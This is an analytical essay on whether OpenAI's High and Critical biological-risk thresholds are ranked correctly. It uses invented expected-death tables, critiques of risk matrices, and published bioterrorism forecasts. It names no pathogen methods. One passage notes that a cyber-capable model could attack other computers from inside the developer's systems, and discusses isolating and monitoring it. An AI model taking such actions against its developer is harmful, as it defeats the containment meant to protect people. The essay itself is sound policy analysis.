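OpenAI's later plans mostly cover how it trains and contains its models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal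 use and public release.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed none among its newest entries on 10 November, and the GPT-6.2 system card still classifies models as High or Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* isn't the replacement, since it came out three months before OpenAI announced the rewrite.

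The biological row therefore still has its April 2025 wording. The August announcement doesn't mention novices, experts or novel agents, so there is no sign yet that OpenAI plans to change the pairing. A rewrite prompted by cybersecurity and by models acting without permission could easily leave the pairing unchanged.

### What would happen with a biological Critical finding?

OpenAI would probably act before it was certain and pause only part of the work, as it did with Astra. It might then release the model with its most dangerous biological abilities restricted to approved users. In August, OpenAI compared its response to Astra with its preparations in June 2025 for a model at High in biology.

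OpenAI has begun preparing for a biological finding. It is developing four detailed scenarios for the Critical level and has expanded its list of possible safeguards with help from outside experts. Better protection of model weights and stronger refusals would be useful in both biology and cybersecurity.

But a biological finding would be much harder to confirm. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating for Astra, largely because it could let the model build working attacks and observe the results. Assessors can't do the same with a novel pathogen, and their indirect tests might never give a clear answer. OpenAI could then face a long pause with no obvious way to end it, or be strongly tempted to decide that the evidence was good enough.

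The evidence is also easier to make safe in cybersecurity. After testing Astra, OpenAI sent the flaws it had found to people who could repair them, so the tests improved defenses. Disclosing a workable new pathogen would help attackers immediately, while a vaccine or treatment could take months or years. For the same reason, OpenAI's argument that defenders should get powerful cyber tools before attackers do is weaker in biology. Researchers could use a biological model to develop countermeasures, but they couldn't distribute them as quickly as a software update.

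The risk during development differs too. A model with Astra's abilities could attack other computers from inside OpenAI's own systems, so isolating and monitoring it directly reduce the danger. A model that helps an expert develop a pathogen needs the expert, a laboratory and materials, so the main concerns before release would be theft of the model and misuse by somebody with internal access. Isolation helps against theft, but to catch misuse, monitors would have to recognize dangerous biology in an employee's apparently ordinary research questions rather than spot an attempted break-in.

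## Does the order of severity hold up?

OpenAI requires more of itself at Critical than at High, which implies that Critical is worse. But it justifies High by the frequency of attacks and Critical by the size of a single attack, and comparing frequency with size requires a common unit.

### One scale for both levels

Expected deaths are the simplest unit to use:

added deaths a year = attempts a year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

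The middle term is uplift. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the rise is 0.009.

The next table uses only invented numbers, with novices making one attempt a year and experts one a century. The minor agent kills 1,000 people, which is near the bottom of what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

| Person and agent | OpenAI's level | Attempts a year | Rise in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
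|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, minor known agent | High | 1 | 0.009 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Novice, known pandemic agent | High | 1 | 0.009 | 1,000,000 | 9,000 |
| Expert, known pandemic agent | None | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Expert, novel agent | Critical | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Novice, novel agent | None | 1 | 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

Whether Critical is worse than High depends on which known agent the novice makes. The Critical case is more than 500 times as bad as the High case if the novice makes the minor agent, but the High case is nearly twice as bad as the Critical case if the novice makes the pandemic agent.

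The largest figure is for a novice with a novel agent. No level covers that combination, but a model that made it possible would often reach Critical by helping experts too.

A small change in assumptions would alter this ranking. If experts made an attempt every 50 years instead of every 100, a difference too small to detect in the historical record, the Critical case would rise to 10,000 deaths a year and tie for first place.

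The rise in the chance of success is even less certain, because OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. For the known pandemic agent in the table, those two readings give 100 and 1,000,000 added deaths a year, respectively. All the other figures in the table except the first fall between these two.

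The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but more people may attempt an attack once they hear that it has become easier. Suppose novices start with a 0.1% chance of success, and the model both raises it to 1% and doubles the number of attempts. Expected deaths from the known pandemic agent then rise by 19,000 a year, compared with 9,000 if the number of attempts stays the same.

### Why labels can misrank risks

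Many organizations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a table that turns a rating for frequency and a rating for severity into a priority level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had tested whether these tables improve decisions, and examined their mathematics. OpenAI's thresholds resemble a risk matrix, but use skill and novelty instead of frequency and severity. Skill is a rough substitute for frequency, because there are far more novices than experts, and novelty is a rough substitute for severity.

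*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox that compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, so the leak with the larger spills would rank as high risk and the other as medium. Yet the leak ranked medium loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the one ranked high.

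Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, summarizes Cox's wider findings. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, as OpenAI's High level does with the two novices in the table.

Matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that ranking hazards at random can then work better than using the matrix. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A simple matrix calls a hazard "low" if both numbers are below 0.5 and "medium" if one of them is above it. The risk, measured as frequency times severity, is more than 0.125 for every "low" hazard and less than 0.125 for every "medium" one, so the matrix ranks the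 two groups in the wrong order.

OpenAI's levels follow a similar pattern, with familiar attacks that many people might try at High and unprecedented ones that few could manage at Critical. This pattern doesn't prove that the order is wrong. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) checked Cox's argument against data on infections from blood transfusions. They confirmed the problem but found that its practical effect was limited. The only way to find out whether OpenAI's levels are in the right order is to estimate the numbers.

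### What published estimates imply

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, is the closest thing to a real version of the table. It considers "lone wolf" attackers, individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organization. Righetti estimates how many such people have the means to make a virus, how many could succeed, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

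Without new help from AI, his central estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate would rise to 14,000 if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a known virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. It would reach 52,000 if AI or other tools also provided a virus design that most members of a panel of security experts thought comparable to COVID-19. None of these figures allows for new safeguards.

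Multiplying Righetti's central estimates separately for each group shows who accounts for the risk from known viruses.

| Group | People with the means | Could make the virus, before and after AI help | Share of epidemic risk before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%; 40% | About 74% | About 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%; 11% | About 19% | About 60% |
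| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%; 1% | About 6% | About 18% |

Without AI help, experts account for most of the risk because they are much more likely to succeed and, Righetti assumes, at least ten times as likely to try. But almost 90% of the increase from AI help comes from the other two groups, which supports OpenAI's decision to base High on novices. The experts' share of the increase is still more than 1,000 deaths a year, and OpenAI assigns no level to their combination of skill and agent.

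Righetti doesn't estimate the Critical case separately, but his figures can be used for a crude comparison. If the PhDs get the deadlier virus design but no help in the laboratory, and the new virus is no harder to make than a known one, the same multiplication gives about 15,000 added deaths a year. The figure for novices who get help with known viruses is about 21,000. Both estimates are higher than Righetti's published medians, so they are useful only for comparison, and they are much too close to rank. The model also leaves out states and larger groups, which are the most likely to develop a novel weapon, so it probably understates deaths in the Critical case.

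Six specialists who reviewed the model gave OpenAI's order more support. Their median estimates of yearly deaths were 5,000 without the AI help, 7,000 with help on known viruses, and 68,000 with the deadlier design as well. They expected much less harm than Righetti did from wider access to known viruses, and more from a deadlier virus. Because they had seen his estimates first, their agreement with him on other points is weaker evidence than their disagreement here.

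The worse virus didn't have to be new, though. Righetti's condition is about how severe an outbreak would be, and he thinks AI might meet it by finding something new or by combining sensitive results from existing papers. The specialists' answers are evidence that severity matters a great deal, but only indirect evidence that novelty does.

All these estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% ranges are about 1,200 to 305,000 for the 14,000 figure and about 4,000 to 985,000 for the 52,000 figure. The reviewers' ranges widened as the questions depended on more assumptions about the world, spanning a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

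*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey on a narrower question, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change that chance.

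The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The generalists' answers were similar. Each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Using Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same rise would add 30,000.

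The survey is good evidence that informed people take the High scenario seriously. It can't show whether Critical is worse, because an epidemic that killed 200,000 people and one that killed 200 million would both count as exceeding 100,000.

Most of the experts also misjudged how soon AI would match the top virology team. They expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Read literally, the median expert's answers imply that the yearly risk is already about 1.5%. But the results of the Active Site trial suggest that the test is a weaker sign of danger than the experts assumed.

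### The case for putting Critical higher

One reason to rank Critical higher is that a novel agent might get past existing defenses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA mostly screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, so an agent unlike any of those might go unnoticed. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a proposal for a central AI system that would also model how an ordered sequence might affect human cells. If its predictions were good enough, a novel agent would have less of an advantage over a known one.

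Vaccines also take time. The first COVID-19 vaccines to pass large trials were ready about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. By then, the official death toll was around 1.5 million.

But defenses against some known agents are also weak. Most countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination decades ago, so most younger people have no immunity, although governments hold vaccine stockpiles. There is also almost no immunity to H5N1 bird flu in the population, according to Panjabi (2026) in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*. Current drugs might, on the other hand, work well against a novel agent.

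In the invented example, weaker defenses would mean more deaths per successful attack. If the novel agent killed 20 million people instead of 10 million, the Critical case would rise to 10,000 deaths a year, more than the figure for a novice with a known pandemic agent. But the figure for a novice with the novel agent would also double, to 20,000. Because the expert and the novice would be using the same agent, this argument can justify ranking dangerous novel agents above known ones, but not limiting Critical to experts. OpenAI could reply that it names experts only because they are the first people a model would be able to help.

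Another argument is that the worst cases deserve more weight than expected deaths give them. The formula treats one attack that kills ten million people as equal to ten thousand attacks that each kill a thousand. But Righetti expects governments to improve their defenses after the first few small attacks. A pandemic might not give them that chance, and it could cause further deaths by overwhelming hospitals and disrupting food supplies.

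This is a reasonable value judgment, and a modest extra weight is enough to support OpenAI's order. Suppose killing ten times as many people counts as 20 times as bad. This has the same effect as doubling the deaths from the novel agent, so Critical again ranks above High. But the extra weight depends only on the number of deaths, so it would also apply to a known agent that could kill ten million people.

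It also puts more emphasis on the part of the estimate that is hardest to know. Most of Righetti's sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but much of that comes from a small chance of more than 100 million deaths. Without such extreme cases, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters seem to think extreme cases are less likely in human-caused epidemics than the history of natural ones implies. Righetti suggests that designing such a virus may be especially hard.

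OpenAI's best defense is that the levels rank the precautions a model needs, not the deaths it is expected to cause. The harm at High comes from giving many people access to a model, so most of it can't happen before release. The harm at Critical could come from one expert, who might be an employee or work for whoever stole the model. So it makes sense for OpenAI to require protections against misuse before a High model is released, but while a Critical model is still being developed.

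Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity determined which precautions the model needed and when. It did not mean that the model was too dangerous to release.

The survey also suggests that safeguards can control much of the risk at High. The median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, in a scenario where the leading models were proprietary, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. OpenAI controls only its own part of these safeguards, and Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that a US Senate bill to expand screening had not advanced since January. The institute's summary gives no similar estimate for safeguards against novel agents.

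This defense explains why some dangers require protection during development, but not why only novel ones should qualify. One expert with access to an unreleased model could also use it to make a known pandemic agent, and OpenAI assigns no level to that case. Novel agents do need different filters, but that is a weak reason to let development continue when the agent is known and just as deadly.

OpenAI also cannot keep precautions and expected harm entirely separate. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN risks, which are the two factors in expected harm, and considers both when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework does not give the estimates or the level of risk that OpenAI would accept.

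### Filling every cell

The most obvious fix is to give every combination of skill and agent a level. *AI and biological risk*, a forecasting post, uses more steps than OpenAI does. The post said that AI could already help experts acquire and deploy biological weapons, predicted that it would help novices do so by late 2025, and treated research on novel weapons as a separate ability. Its first step therefore covers an expert with a known agent.

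OpenAI could fill its gaps without adding levels. If it removed the word "known" from the High threshold, as it has sometimes done in its system cards, High would include novices with novel agents. If it also added experts to High, every combination that causes severe harm would be rated at least High.

Adding experts might have required OpenAI to apply High safeguards ten months before it did, because o1-preview already helped experts with known threats. Now that OpenAI's leading models are already at High, the change would matter mainly for specialized models.

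More levels wouldn't fix the order, though. OpenAI would still have to decide whether an expert with a known pandemic agent is worse than a novice with a minor one, and it can't tell that from the words "expert" and "known". Dividing agents by severity would double the four combinations to eight, each needing its own tests.

### Replacing novelty with severity

A simpler fix is to define Critical by how much harm an agent could do, whether or not it is new. Google DeepMind's current framework and Meta's both emphasize harm more than novelty. In the invented example, this definition would put every combination with a pandemic agent (3,000 to 10,000 added deaths a year) at Critical and leave only the minor agent (nine added deaths a year) at High.

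Severity is also easier to judge than novelty for many known agents, because doctors and historians have records of the agents' effects. It is harder to judge for novel agents, whose effects nobody has observed. According to Talbot's summary of Cox, people can't categorize severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A company under commercial pressure might decide that an unfamiliar agent would probably be mild.

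The main obstacle for OpenAI is probably the change's effect on its current models, which it already rates High for known threats in general. If Critical included known pandemic agents, OpenAI would have to show that its models can't give novices meaningful help with those agents, or apply the duty to halt development. That requirement is demanding, but whether the models can give such help is the question that matters most for public safety, and OpenAI doesn't have to answer it under the present thresholds.

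OpenAI could soften the change by requiring Critical protections for known pandemic agents but reserving the halt for cases where it lacks adequate safeguards. This is close to how it treated Astra.

### Setting a limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies start by deciding how much risk they are willing to accept. Such a risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, unlike the High and Critical levels.

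Other industries already use such limits. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The result of applying the nuclear limits to Righetti's estimate depends heavily on the form of the limit. If the 12,000 added deaths a year he estimates were spread evenly across the world's eight billion people, each person's yearly risk of death would rise by about 1.5 in a million. That is just above the "broadly acceptable" level and far below the unacceptable one. But in his model those deaths would come from rare epidemics that kill millions, and many people would consider that worse than the same number of deaths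 in separate accidents.

Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds are more often several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single number. A regulator could cap the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people and set a much lower cap for one that kills a million. This would suit OpenAI's problem well because it limits both how often attacks happen, which is the concern at High, and how large the worst one is, the concern at Critical. It would also make explicit how much extra weight the worst cases get.

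The paper gives several other reasons to set such limits. They could bring companies' decisions closer to what the public cares about, and they make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its test results. They also don't commit a company too early to particular safety measures.

The main weakness is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights, but there have been few biological attacks to study. Righetti's range around 14,000 deaths is so wide that a company with a limit of 10,000 could argue that it was far below or far above the limit. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates.

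They therefore recommend an indirect approach. A company should decide how much risk it will accept, work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and then base most of its decisions on those capabilities. The limit should inform the choice of capability thresholds but not fully determine it. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear, although companies can start experimenting now.

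Righetti's report shows what this could look like in biology. Its main condition is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who succeed at a laboratory task in a randomized trial. The report thus puts a number on the "meaningful" help that OpenAI leaves undefined, and links that number to an estimate of deaths that others can dispute. Righetti concludes that crossing the threshold would amount to severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which refers to thousands of deaths. The match is inexact because the definition doesn't say whether it means deaths in one event or expected deaths per year.

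### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

Panjabi's 2026 proposal relies on observable events instead of estimates. When H5N1 killed a girl in Cambodia in 2023, his White House team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. The team checked for unusual numbers of cases in nearby hospitals, found none, and did not alert the president.

For AI, he would watch for someone without advanced training using a model to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgment. He would also watch for an order for a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, and for proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs these signs with independent testing of models before release, tools for tracing biological designs, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

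This avoids much of the argument about what "known" and "novel" mean and focuses on the step from a digital design to a physical agent, where the Active Site trial found that novices still struggle. But a real attacker's order for dangerous DNA would be a very late warning. Somebody would also have to recognize the sequence as dangerous, which is hardest when it doesn't resemble any listed sequence. Signs that researchers could safely produce in a trial with harmless materials are more useful for setting a company's thresholds.

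Even with a correct ranking, OpenAI wouldn't know which safeguards to build first. A later paper by Cox, *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (2009), showed that working down a priority list can waste effort when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. This applies to biological safeguards. A filter that blocks detailed help with growing viruses makes known and novel agents harder to produce, for novices and experts alike. If attackers find a way around it, all of those risks rise together. OpenAI would therefore need to compare sets of safeguards by how much they reduce the total risk, including the risk from combinations of skill and agent that its levels leave out.
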